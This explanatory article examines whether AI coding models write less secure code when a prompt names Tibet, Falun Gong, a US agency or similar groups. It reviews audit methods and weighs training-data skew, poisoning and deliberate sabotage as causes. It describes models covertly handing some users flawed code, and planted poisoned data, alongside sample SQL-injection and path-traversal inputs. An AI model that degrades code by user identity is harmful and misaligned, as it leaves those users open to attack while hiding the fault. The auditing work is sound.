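# Regional skew and poisoning in code training data as causes of unequal code security

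## The claim that uneven training data makes code less safe for some groups

Some AI models write less secure code when a request names a particular place or group, even though the name is irrelevant to the task. One proposed cause is the training data. Code connected with some regions may be scarcer, lower in quality, or written by less experienced programmers, and someone may have tampered with it. A model trained on such code could repeat its faults when a request mentions that region.

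The claim reached a wide audience in September 2025, when the Washington Post reported on tests by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike had sent DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system, requests in English for programs, varying the stated user or location. According to the Tom's Hardware article *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, 22.8 percent of the answers contained flaws when the request was for a program to run an industrial control system, and 42.1 percent did when the stated user was the Islamic State. Code for Tibet, Taiwan and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, was also worse, while code for the United States was the best. DeepSeek did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

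### Sabotage, data or generalisation

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, and other experts offered three explanations. One is that the developer may have deliberately built the system to give disfavoured groups bad code, in line with government policy. Flawed code is harder to notice than a refusal, and it leaves the recipient open to hacking later. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Post that people had worried about this "largely without evidence".

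Another explanation is that the training data is at fault. *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*, an article by midian182 on the technology site TechSpot, relays a broad version of this explanation, in which programmers in Tibet might have less experience or someone might already have compromised their code. *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, published by The Decoder, gives a narrower version, that regions like Tibet may have fewer good programming sources.

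On the remaining account nobody intends the flaws and the regional code may be perfectly sound. The model has picked up from its training that a region is rebellious, and it generalises from there to worse help for the people in it. (Meyers's company also raised a commercial possibility, that DeepSeek was trying harder to win American customers. That might account for the good American results. It does not account for the Islamic State's code coming out worse than code for an unnamed operator.)

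Two months later CrowdStrike published its own technical account, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company wrote that it lacked the information to determine the cause. It thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its model specifically to write insecure code, and leaned towards emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad and unintended bad effects. CrowdStrike was the best-placed proponent of the data explanation, but its account did not discuss the quality of regional code, so that explanation rests on a suggestion made to a newspaper.

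Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the supplier sabotaged the model, a buyer can drop the supplier. If the cause is bad regional code in the training data, the developer needs to clean or rebalance that data, and changing suppliers would help little if competitors had collected the same public code. If the model generalised from political training, the developer needs to change that training.

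While this claim remains unsettled, the US Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove them, along with third-party products built on them. The order is dated July 24, 2026 and was published on October 20. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek. The order is weak evidence of concern about unequal code. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the department's main worry was that government data could reach China. The department also said the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but none of the sources that Bot Mutiny lists from the order's footnotes tests code written for different groups.

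On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Its fifth finding is that the security properties of these models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees supported this finding by citing audits in which researchers found less secure code under politically sensitive prompts. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the report's twelve recommendations include a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and a programme to evaluate such models systematically. The bar makes sense as a response to deliberate sabotage by a developer, but it would not address faults in public code that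 American developers also use for training.

### How developers make a code model

A code model is a large language model, a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developer first gathers a corpus of web pages, documentation and source code, with much of the code coming from public repositories where programmers share their work. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the training procedure computes a penalty of −log p and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

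The training penalty does not distinguish safe code from unsafe code. If programmers often make a certain mistake, that mistake is a likely continuation, so a model that predicts well will reproduce it about as often as they do.

In post-training, developers train the model further on sample answers, ratings and rewards, which shapes how it answers requests and which ones it refuses. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) describe developers addressing security at several stages by removing known malicious patterns from the corpus, having people rate the security of outputs, and screening finished answers. They write that vulnerable code still gets into the corpus because public code inevitably contains it.

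### What a vulnerability is and how researchers find one

A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can exploit. Suppose a website looks up a customer with this line:

`query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

The line pastes whatever the visitor typed into a database command. This works when the visitor types Alice, but typing `' OR '1'='1` changes the command to select every row where the name is empty or 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer. Sending the command and the typed text separately prevents this, because the database then never treats the text as part of the command. This flaw is called SQL injection, and it is number CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws.

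Code like this passes an ordinary test, so a user may never notice the flaw. Morkonda and colleagues compare two responses to the same prompt, which asked for a web page that sends back an image by name. Both programs would have shown the image, but the one from Google's Gemini opened any file the visitor asked for, so a request for `../../etc/passwd` could fetch a system file. IBM's watsonx used a library function that confines the visitor to one folder.

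Researchers judge the security of generated code in three main ways, and the choice of method affects the result. One is static analysis, which examines a program without running it. CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, turns the code into a database and traces, for instance, whether text from a visitor can reach a dangerous command. It is consistent, but it finds only what someone has written a query for. Morkonda and colleagues looked for twelve kinds of weakness, and the existing CodeQL queries found no instances of six of them.

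For those they used an LLM judge, a second language model told to read the code and report flaws. CrowdStrike also used one. Such a judge can detect that a login check is missing, which is hard for a pattern-matching tool, but it also makes mistakes that nobody can predict from a list of rules. The most direct method is to run the program on an isolated machine and attack it. A successful break-in proves that the program has a flaw, but the program may still be insecure if the attack fails. Answers that do not run have to be handled separately.

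### How insecure AI-written code is in general

A model's vulnerability rate, the share of its answers that contain a vulnerability, is high for everyone. Veracode, a company that sells security testing, has measured more than 100 models in four rounds. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the average model passed 56 percent of the security tests, compared with 55 percent when the series began. Nearly all of the code compiled, but in about 44 percent of cases the models introduced a flaw from the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of the most serious risks to web applications. The prompts, like those a hurried programmer might write, gave no special instruction about security. In late October, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described slow progress, with Claude and GPT-6 models in the lead.

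CrowdStrike and Veracode used different tasks and judges, so their figures don't show that DeepSeek, at 22.8 percent, was twice as safe as the average model. Morkonda and colleagues, for example, chose 81 prompts because each invites a known weakness. A meaningful comparison stays within one test, keeping the model, tasks and judge the same and changing only the cue. The cue is the part of the prompt that names a place, group, organisation or type of developer and should make no difference. (CrowdStrike calls its cues "trigger words", but in research on tampering a trigger is a pattern that an attacker has planted.) The security gap is the difference in vulnerability rate between two prompts that differ only in their cue.

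Insecure code is common and comes from everywhere, so insecure code from Tibet would not be enough to produce a gap. For the training data to explain a gap, the Tibetan code would have to be less secure than the rest.

### What the data explanation requires

For regional training data to cause a security gap, four things have to be true together.

1. Code linked to the region is in the corpus. The link also has to be visible in the text, e.g. in a comment, a web address or the description of a project. A programmer's home town does nothing if it appears only in an account profile that the developer of the model never collected. Tibet at least has websites and software. It is much harder to picture a large body of public code by the Islamic State, whose name went with the worst results in the Post's report.

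2. That code is less secure than other code for the same kind of task. Inexperience could bring this about, as could old software that nobody maintains, or a collection made up mostly of student exercises.

3. The model connects the cue in the prompt with that code. CrowdStrike's cues were short English phrases such as "based in Tibet". Programmers in the region may well comment their code in Tibetan or Chinese and have no reason to mention where they are.

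4. The connection survives post-training. Ratings that favour secure answers could wash it out, or could miss it if the raters never saw a prompt that named the region.

The effect of uneven training data depends heavily on whether the model associates the region's name with less secure code. Suppose a hypothetical corpus holds 100,000 login scripts that don't mention the region, of which 20 percent are vulnerable, and 500 that do, of which 40 percent are vulnerable. A model that learns to treat the two sets separately will write vulnerable login scripts 40 percent of the time when the prompt names the region and 20 percent of the time otherwise. A model that ignores the region's name will, after training on the same corpus, write them at the pooled rate of 20.1 percent (20,200 of 100,500) for everybody, leaving no gap.

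The same arithmetic counts against scarcity alone as an explanation. With fewer regional scripts, the model has less from which to learn a separate pattern, so its answers should move towards the general average, not below it. Scarcity could still make code less safe where a task needs local knowledge, such as the rules of a regional payment system, but a password form is much the same in Lhasa and Ohio.

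The explanation requires all four conditions to hold, so doubts about each one add up to greater doubt about the whole. If each condition has a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 24 percent (0.7 to the fourth power).

Some newer audits don't fit the regional explanation well. The consulting firm Booz Allen reported in *What’s in America’s Code Technical Appendix* that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, described a similar result for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and an American defence contractor. A shortage of American code is unlikely to explain these results, because such code is plentiful. Booz Allen does mention training data as a factor, but according to Help Net Security's *The security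 questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, it means data shaped by Chinese information controls, together with the methods developers use to steer answers. This explanation doesn't depend on programmers in some regions writing worse code.

Tampering is a special case of the data explanation. In data poisoning, an attacker adds material to a corpus to change what the trained model does. An attacker who published many insecure scripts, each with the region's name close by, would supply both the bad code and its link to the cue. This could work even if the region's real programmers were no worse than anyone else. It differs from midian182's suggestion that Tibetan code "could have already been compromised". Hackers who break into a Tibetan group's software want to harm its users. If the damaged code later ends up in a corpus, it makes the regional code less secure, but the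 hackers did not deliberately pair it with the region's name, so the model still has to learn that link. Both cases could produce the same gap, and an auditor who saw only the model's answers could not tell them apart.

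## Measuring whether code security depends on whom the code is for

An investigator has to establish that there is a security gap before looking for its cause in the training data. One pair of answers can illustrate a gap, but ruling out chance takes many more, because a model picks its tokens partly at random and the same prompt may produce safe code the first time and unsafe code the second. CrowdStrike published one such pair. For a request involving PayPal payments, DeepSeek-R1 produced a secure PHP program. When the prompt added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, the program contained hard-coded secrets, extracted user input unsafely and wasn't valid PHP, although it came with an assurance that it followed "PayPal's best practices".

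### The steps of an audit

An audit repeats a comparison of this kind until chance averages out. In practice that means the following.

1. Write the tasks first and keep their wording fixed. Each should give a careless programmer an opportunity for a security mistake, as a login page or a database search does.
2. Put the cue in one place, usually the system prompt (the standing instruction that a model receives ahead of the user's request), and change nothing else there.
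3. Add neutral controls. Extra words of any kind can alter an answer, so the auditor needs to know what "for a local football club" does before blaming "based in Tibet" for anything. The best control matches the cue in everything except the suspected cause. For a bank in Tibet, that would be a bank in Bhutan or Montana.
4. Send each prompt several times, and settle the number in advance.
5. Have a judge score the code without seeing the cue, and check a sample of its scores against those of human experts.
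6. Count refusals, unfinished answers and programs that do not run separately from vulnerable code.
7. Compare cue and control task by task, and allow for the number of cues tried.

If v(t, c) is the share of vulnerable answers to task t under cue c, the security gap over T tasks is

G = (1/T) × Σ [v(t, cue) − v(t, control)]

Each task serves as its own comparison. A difficult task raises both terms and so drops out of the difference.

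The auditor also has to record which copy of the model answered. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers departed from those of the other models in all ten categories, but answers from a copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. Two auditors could therefore both test "DeepSeek-R1" and get different results. Security research often omits such details. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security and found at least one of nine common pitfalls in every paper. The pitfalls include unclear model versions, inaccurate labels from a model acting as judge, and results that depend on the exact phrasing of a prompt.

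### How large the Tibet effect is

CrowdStrike followed much of this procedure in its study of DeepSeek-R1. The company wrote 50 tasks in ten categories, such as web development and cryptography, and added phrases to the sentence "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". A phrase could name a context ("for a healthcare provider"), a place or group ("run by Uyghurs"), or both. This made 121 configurations. That total would fit 13 named organisations tested alone plus 12 general contexts combined with nine geopolitical endings, if "none" counts as an option in each list. CrowdStrike ran every prompt five times, which gave 250 answers per configuration and 30,250 per model. It ran the full model itself to avoid any filters that DeepSeek might have added to its app.

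With no cue, 19 percent of the answers were vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for "an industrial control system based in Tibet", the rate was 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike described this as an increase of almost 50 percent, but the increase calculated from the rounded figures is 43 percent, or 8.2 percentage points.

A standard test for two proportions estimates how easily luck could produce such a difference. It divides the difference by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between two samples of this size. The pooled rate is 23.1 percent, so

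z = (0.272 − 0.190) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)) = 0.082 / 0.0377 ≈ 2.2

When there is no real difference, a z this far from zero turns up about 3 percent of the time. That would pass the usual 5 percent threshold if CrowdStrike had tried one cue, but it tried 120, so about six would be expected to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. The corrected threshold is 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, which requires a z of about 3.5. To pass, the Tibet rate would have had to reach roughly 33 percent. Even if no cue had any effect, the worst of 120 configurations would probably have a rate of around 25 percent.

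The comparison also changes two things, because the prompt mentions both an industrial control system and Tibet. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the Washington Post's figure of 22.8 percent for industrial control systems in general. If that is the rate when no place is named, the industrial control system accounts for 3.8 of the 8.2 points. The remaining 4.4 points give a z of about 1.1, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four.

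The 22.8 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from a press account published two months before CrowdStrike's own, and it may be an average over all the industrial-control prompts, including those that named the Islamic State. If so, the rate for prompts that named no place was lower than 22.8 percent, and naming Tibet accounts for more of the gap.

DeepSeek may write less secure code for Tibet even if the result in one configuration is weak. If CrowdStrike combined the answers to prompts that mentioned Tibet from all 12 contexts, it had 3,000 to compare with 3,000 answers to prompts that named no place. With samples of that size, it could detect a gap of about three percentage points, even after correcting for testing eight geopolitical cues. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code for Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, and it may have found the effect by pooling answers this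 way. But it doesn't name its statistical test, give the rates for each cue or mention a correction for the number of cues.

The Islamic State result that the Post reports, 42.1 percent, is stronger. DeepSeek refused 61 percent of that group's requests, which might leave only about 98 answers about industrial control systems. Even so, the comparison with 22.8 percent gives a z of about 3.6, just past the corrected threshold. This is decent evidence that DeepSeek's code varies with the user, but weak evidence that region matters. The Islamic State is a terrorist group that Western models refuse to help, and a model might well write worse code for it even with no regional code in its training data.

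All of these calculations treat the 250 answers as independent, but they aren't, because each task was answered five times. The Tibet gap amounts to about 20 extra vulnerable answers. Those could come from four tasks on which DeepSeek went from failing none of its five attempts to failing all five, or from 20 tasks with one extra failure each. Four tasks would all change in the same direction by chance one time in eight, as often as four coins all land on the same side, but 20 tasks doing so would be hard to dismiss as chance. CrowdStrike's totals are compatible with either pattern, and distinguishing between them would require the results for each task.

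Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter carried by the legal and security site Lawfare, complained that CrowdStrike "might be cherry-picking particularly egregious results". CrowdStrike gave a rate for one very specific scenario and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet outside industrial control. Uren assumed that the missing rates were less bad. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to the comparison models. A Western open model had a baseline of 16 percent, but CrowdStrike published no vulnerability rates for Western models with the cues added, so readers can't tell whether those models also wrote worse code for Tibet.

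### Errors by the judge

These percentages are based on a language model's scores of the code, from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the model, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen answers by the same rules. The model correctly judged whether code was vulnerable in 91 percent of cases, with about eight mistakes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real flaws it caught with the share of flagged flaws that were real, was 0.89.

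That accuracy is respectable, and errors that are equally common for every cue would make a gap look smaller. If the judge correctly flags a share s of the vulnerable programs and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, the measured gap is (s − f) times the true gap. With s at 90 percent and f at 8 percent, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 8.2 points.

Errors that depend on the cue are more dangerous, because they can create a gap where none exists. Suppose that DeepSeek's code for Tibet is as safe as its other code, but the judge wrongly flags 15 percent of safe programs instead of 5 percent when it sees the word "Tibet". About 81 percent of the programs are safe, so the measured rate of vulnerable code rises by 8.1 points, almost exactly the gap that CrowdStrike found. A check of 85 answers could not reveal this, since it covers less than one answer per configuration.

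Biased wording in a prompt can sway judges of this kind. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested how such wording affects language models' ability to detect vulnerabilities. On C and C++ code with neutral wording, Meta's Llama 3.3 flagged 52 percent of the vulnerable programs and 49 percent of the safe ones. With a favourable "halo" cue, it flagged 38 and 34 percent. Llama 4 fell from about 91 percent on both kinds of program to 54 and 57 percent when the wording framed the code positively. Unlike CrowdStrike's judge, these models were barely better than chance at the task, so the size of the shifts may not carry over. The shifts are still a good reason to hide such cues from the judge, which CrowdStrike does not mention doing in its description of its method.

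Deleting the cue from the judge's instructions isn't always enough, because it can reappear in the code, in a page title or a comment. One of CrowdStrike's test websites was named "Uyghurs Unchained". An auditor can replace such names with neutral ones before scoring. The auditor can also paste the sensitive name into code that the model wrote for a neutral user. If the score changes, the name is biasing the judge.

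### Five models and an American government cue

In May 2026 Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and one American model, using cues modelled on CrowdStrike's. *What's in America's Code?* (Booz Allen, 2026) compares how vulnerable each model's code was with and without a statement that the code was for the US government. Fox News reported the same changes in vulnerability for the Chinese models. The refusal rates in the table come from separate prompts, in which a US agency wanted software for work that China's government would oppose.

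| Model | Change in vulnerability score with the US government cue | Refusal rate on China-related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

In the first column, Qwen3-Coder accounts for most of the effect, DeepSeek changes little, and Kimi shows no effect, so the results don't support a simple contrast between Chinese and American models. Help Net Security noted that Kimi also had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, below Claude's, although Booz Allen wrote in its summary that Chinese models produced less secure code in general.

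These percentages are relative changes in a score, so they are not comparable with CrowdStrike's percentage points. A 130 percent rise could be from 0.5 to 1.15 or from 1.5 to 3.45. Booz Allen gives no margin of error and no count of the programs behind each change. In a webinar published with Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, the company's staff said they scored the code by combining static analysis, a language model's review and a search for known bad patterns. They also said that Claude wrote a lot more code when the customer was a federal agency. The score may count flaws per line, since the technical appendix refers to Kimi's "vulnerability density". If so, Claude could have improved its score by 18 percent by writing 22 percent more code with the same number of flaws.

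According to the webinar, Booz Allen's test software adds runs beyond the number originally planned when it finds a hint of an effect. This tends to exaggerate effects, because the runs that gave the hint were partly lucky and stay in the total. Suppose luck alone makes a cue look 15 points worse in the first batch, and a second batch of equal size shows no difference. The combined result is still 7.5 points worse. An auditor can avoid this by using the first batch only to choose which cues to follow up, and testing those on the new runs alone. Booz Allen's staff didn't say whether they did so.

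### Cues that change more than the place

A cue can carry information that should affect the code. In some experiments, Booz Allen replaced the short cue with a background story. The neutral story is two brief sentences about a senior software engineer with a project to build. The American one describes a defence contractor whose code "undergoes rigorous security review", names two government security standards and mentions pride in "hardened, production-grade code".

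Comparing those two partly measures the effect of asking for secure code, which can be large. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an experiment in which a short security-focused opening reduced vulnerabilities in GPT-4o's code by up to 56 percent. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) tests the effect of such wording by comparing plain requests with ones that tell the model to act as a security researcher.

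Booz Allen evidently saw the problem, because it wrote two stories about engineers at telecoms companies, one bound by Chinese security standards and the other by American ones, with almost the same wording otherwise. The example prompt for its headline result, the 130 percent figure for Qwen3-Coder, uses a short cue with no security language, so that figure probably doesn't come from the story about a defence contractor.

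But even the short cue changes more than the country. A model might reasonably give a government agency's admin console more features than an anonymous user's, and each added feature can introduce a flaw. The natural control is another country's government, and Booz Allen's 27 conditions include "a People's Republic of China central government agency". They also include a football fan club, a personal blog, a photographer's portfolio and a restaurant. The headline chart uses none of these and compares the American agency only with no cue at all, so it can't show whether a difference arises because the customer is American, because it is a government agency, or because the prompt specifies any customer.

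CrowdStrike's second demonstration has a similar weakness. CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a community website for Uyghurs, using a longer prompt that contained several cues. The site worked, but anybody could open its administration panel without logging in. Every repetition had severe flaws, and 35 percent of the sites stored passwords with weak protection or none. A football fan club's site also had flaws, which CrowdStrike called "by no means as severe", without giving numbers. Because the prompt combined several cues, nobody can tell which of them mattered.

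Another objection is that real users don't write prompts like these. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that Booz Allen's prompts contained unnecessary political and institutional keywords that a government employee would be unlikely to use. Booz Allen's staff replied in the webinar that less experienced users often do say whom their code is for. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, gave a better answer, which was that coding agents read existing files, and these often open with a licence notice naming the company or agency that owns them, so the model can receive the cue without anyone typing it. Heim found the study credible but thought the difference was probably not that large in practice. Putting the cue in a licence notice would have been a more realistic test, but none of these studies did so.

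### Refusals and other missing answers

A refusal contains no code and therefore no vulnerability. Counting refusals as safe answers would make a model's code look too secure for a group it refuses to help, so auditors usually exclude refusals. However, the remaining answers may not be typical.

Suppose a model writes vulnerable code for 10 percent of easy requests and 30 percent of hard ones, whoever the user is. With equal numbers of each, its overall rate is 20 percent. If it then refuses 80 percent of one group's easy requests and 10 percent of its hard ones, but answers all other users, it refuses 45 percent of that group's requests overall. Most of the group's remaining answers are to hard requests, so its vulnerability rate rises to 26.4 percent. The measured gap would be 6.4 points, although no request received less secure code than before. If the model refused mainly hard requests,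 the group's measured rate would fall, which could hide a real gap.

DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of the Falun Gong requests in CrowdStrike's test, while Western models almost always wrote the code. In some of these cases, DeepSeek's reasoning text contained a full plan for the program, often with pieces of code, before the model refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike does not break down refusals by task. An auditor who has that breakdown can restrict the comparison to tasks that the model answered under both cues.

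Missing answers are a bigger problem in the other study. Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but scored only 1,016 of them, or 30 percent, for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 conditions, that would be seven or eight programs per combination, covering two languages and several tasks. The firm attributes the loss to refusals, but the refusal rates in the table average only 35 percent, even though they come from prompts designed to provoke refusals. Other runs may have had nothing to score because they asked the model to review existing code. The published account doesn't show which models and cues lost the most answers, and the missing answers could easily produce a change of 5 or 20 percent.

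Booz Allen included a control for the refusals. It paired prompts about China with nearly identical prompts about Russia, such as requests for a tool to detect each government's hackers. A model that refuses only the prompt about China is protecting China, not avoiding that kind of work in general. According to the technical appendix, every Chinese model complied with the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases". That can't be literally true if DeepSeek refused only 8 percent of the China-related tasks. The pairing is also incomplete, since the list has 11 prompts about China and nine about Russia, with no Russian counterpart for a whistleblower app or for a messaging service for Uyghurs abroad.

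The mirror prompts are strong evidence that some Chinese models refuse selectively. Booz Allen used them to compare refusals, not the quality of the code, so they are not evidence about code security. The same design would work well for testing security if each model were given the same database task twice, once for an agency that monitors China's navy and once for an agency that monitors Russia's.

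### Nationality and contest puzzles

The audits by CrowdStrike and Booz Allen used politically charged cues. The training-data explanation should also apply to places without that charge, wherever code from one country is worse than code from another. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Its prompts described the user by nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender (woman, man or non-binary) and seniority (junior or senior developer), for 18 combinations in all. A nineteenth prompt did not describe the user.

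Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were each given 1,055 programming puzzles once under each of the 19 conditions, which produced more than 35,000 usable programs. The descriptions clearly showed up in the models' reasoning texts, with references to nationality in 30 percent of Gemini's and 70 percent of GPT-OSS's. The researchers had also chosen the phrasing of the description, from five options, that left the most traces in the answers, so their design favoured finding an effect.

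The researchers found no systematic pattern in security. Bandit, a static analyser for Python, raised 40 warnings about Gemini's programs, all of low severity. It raised 916 about GPT-OSS's programs, eight of medium severity and the rest low.

The puzzles explain much of this. They come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, where a typical program reads some numbers, calculates something and prints the result. It has no database, no stored passwords and no users who might enter malicious input. Bandit looks for problems such as weak encryption, commands built from user input and unsafe file handling, which contest solutions rarely contain. Gemini's 40 warnings come to about two per condition, so even if one nationality had received twice as many as another, the difference would have been indistinguishable from chance.

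GPT-OSS's warnings allow a slightly better test. The total per condition ranged from 34 to 71, compared with 48 with no description. If the warnings are independent, the difference between 71 and 48 gives a z of about 2.1, which would be notable if it were the only comparison. But Gupta and colleagues point out that 18 comparisons at the 5 percent level have a 60 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The result is evidence against a large effect of nationality in these two models, but a modest effect could have gone undetected. India, Brazil and Spain also all have plenty of programmers, so the study doesn't test what happens with a place as thinly represented as Tibet.

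The same study makes a sounder comparison of correctness, where each program either passes or fails. Gemini solved 78 puzzles when given no description of the developer but failed them when the developer was described as junior, non-binary and Indian. For 40 puzzles, the reverse was true. The test ignores puzzles on which both attempts had the same outcome. If the description made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 78 to 40 would have a probability of about 0.0007, which is below the corrected threshold of 0.0028. This was the only one of Gemini's 18 comparisons to fall below the threshold. A security audit could use the same method by recording whether each program is vulnerable instead of whether it fails.

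Missing answers also distorted one of the study's results. GPT-OSS appeared to do better with every description than with none, by 4.5 percentage points on average. But it ran out of space before finishing its answer on 275 puzzles with no description, compared with about 203 for the average description. The published success rates match those obtained by counting unfinished answers as failures across all 1,055 puzzles. Among finished answers, the success rates are about 49.6 percent without a description and 51.0 percent with one, so most of the apparent benefit disappears.

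### Independent checks

Both firms that reported a gap have something to sell. CrowdStrike sells security software, and its article ends with an invitation to try it. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and technology work for the government, and its report recommends banning Chinese models from government use while praising its own tools for testing them. This doesn't make their results false. CrowdStrike published its full list of cue types, Booz Allen published its tasks and background stories, and neither accused the Chinese developers of deliberate sabotage. It does make their choices about which figures to print more important, and it raises the value of a repeat by someone with no product to promote. (Gupta and colleagues had free use of Gemini from Google, and reported that Gemini did worse with personal descriptions.)

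*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes one such attempt that failed. Working in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gersonkroiz and a collaborator ran 20 tasks five times under each of two prominent CrowdStrike cues and a control. A language model graded the code from 1 to 5, and they saw no noticeable difference. They then tried yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, followed by 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set by Meta and CrowdStrike that uses static analysis instead of a model's judgement, and found no difference in either case.

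The first of these tests was too small to be conclusive. If the true rates were CrowdStrike's 19 and 27.2 percent, a test with 100 answers per cue would detect a difference at the 5 percent significance level only about 28 percent of the time. The static-analysis test would detect it about 64 percent of the time, assuming 282 answers per cue, so its failure to find a significant difference is mild evidence against an effect of that size.

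The replication also had a much higher baseline than CrowdStrike's. Its judge rated 85 percent of DeepSeek's code vulnerable with no cue, compared with 19 percent in CrowdStrike's test, which left little room for a cue to raise the rate. A commenter on the post suspected a faulty judge, but read the answers and concluded that the code was that insecure. The difference must come from the tasks, the grading rules or the copy of the model. gersonkroiz acknowledged having no background in security and said that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design.

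Refusals differed too. On a set of realistic software repairs, DeepSeek began to refuse only after the prompt described the user's company as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group". CrowdStrike had reported that DeepSeek refused 45 percent of the time for Falun Gong, without any mention of terrorism. The two teams may not have been testing the same behaviour, and outsiders can't determine why the results differ without CrowdStrike's tasks and DeepSeek's answers to them.

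The result for Qwen3-Coder has more support, because the separate work that Arghire described points the same way.

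## Telling data causes apart from post-training and instructions

Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has published the corpus behind its coding models, so outsiders can't search it for bad Tibetan code. They can still test the data explanation's predictions. If bad regional code causes the gap, the gap should be wider for regions whose existing code is worse, and it should be present before post-training.

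Unequal code security could also have three causes other than regional skew or poisoning in the code training data. First, post-training may have taught the model political attitudes that spread to its code. Second, the model may have been deliberately instructed, either through a hidden prompt that the provider adds to each request or through training examples that pair disfavoured customers with flawed code. Third, irrelevant details may distract the model. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the models' accuracy fell sharply. A phrase like "run by Uyghurs" in a programming task might similarly make the code worse without any political cause.

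| Test | Poor regional code | Political post-training | Deliberate instruction | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a customer from a country with plenty of good code | No gap, or safer code | Worse code if the model learned to dislike the customer | Worse code if the customer is a target | Slightly worse code, as with any added phrase |
| Name two places with equally little code, one of them sensitive in China | Equal gaps | Gap for the sensitive place only | Gap for the sensitive place only | Equal gaps |
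| Try other companies' models, trained on much the same public code | Similar gaps | Gaps vary with the developer's politics | Gap in the saboteur's model only | Similar gaps |
| Test the model before post-training | Gap already present | Little or no gap | No gap | Gap already present |
| Run the same weights without the provider's prompts and filters | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap vanishes if a hidden prompt caused it | Gap remains |
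| Train a different model on the first one's answers | Gap only if the answers contain the bad code | Gap if the answers convey the attitude | Gap only if the answers contain the flawed code | Nothing passed on |
| Remove the political attitudes from the weights | Gap probably remains | Gap shrinks | Uncertain | Gap remains |

### Worse code for American customers

A model that imitated America's plentiful public code should do no worse for American customers than for anybody else. Yet Booz Allen found much more vulnerable code from Qwen3-Coder when the customer was a US federal agency. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reported that attackers broke into the same model's apps more often when it wrote them for an American defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Luria works for Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies AI models.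 (This is evidently the study that Arghire described, so the two should not count as separate support.)

Regional skew explains the other cues no better. The Islamic State, which had the worst reported rate, isn't a source of public repositories. Falun Gong's followers live in many countries, so they aren't a regional pool of programmers.

The data explanation is still plausible, because a model learns which code appears near which words, and the code near "US defense contractor" differs from American code in general. Real contractors keep most of their work private. The public files that mention them may include student projects, mock-ups and deliberately flawed security-course exercises, in which a military contractor is an obvious target. Similarly, public code that mentions the Islamic State probably comes from people who study it, such as researchers who wrote a quick script to sort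 tweets and never expected anyone to attack the code.

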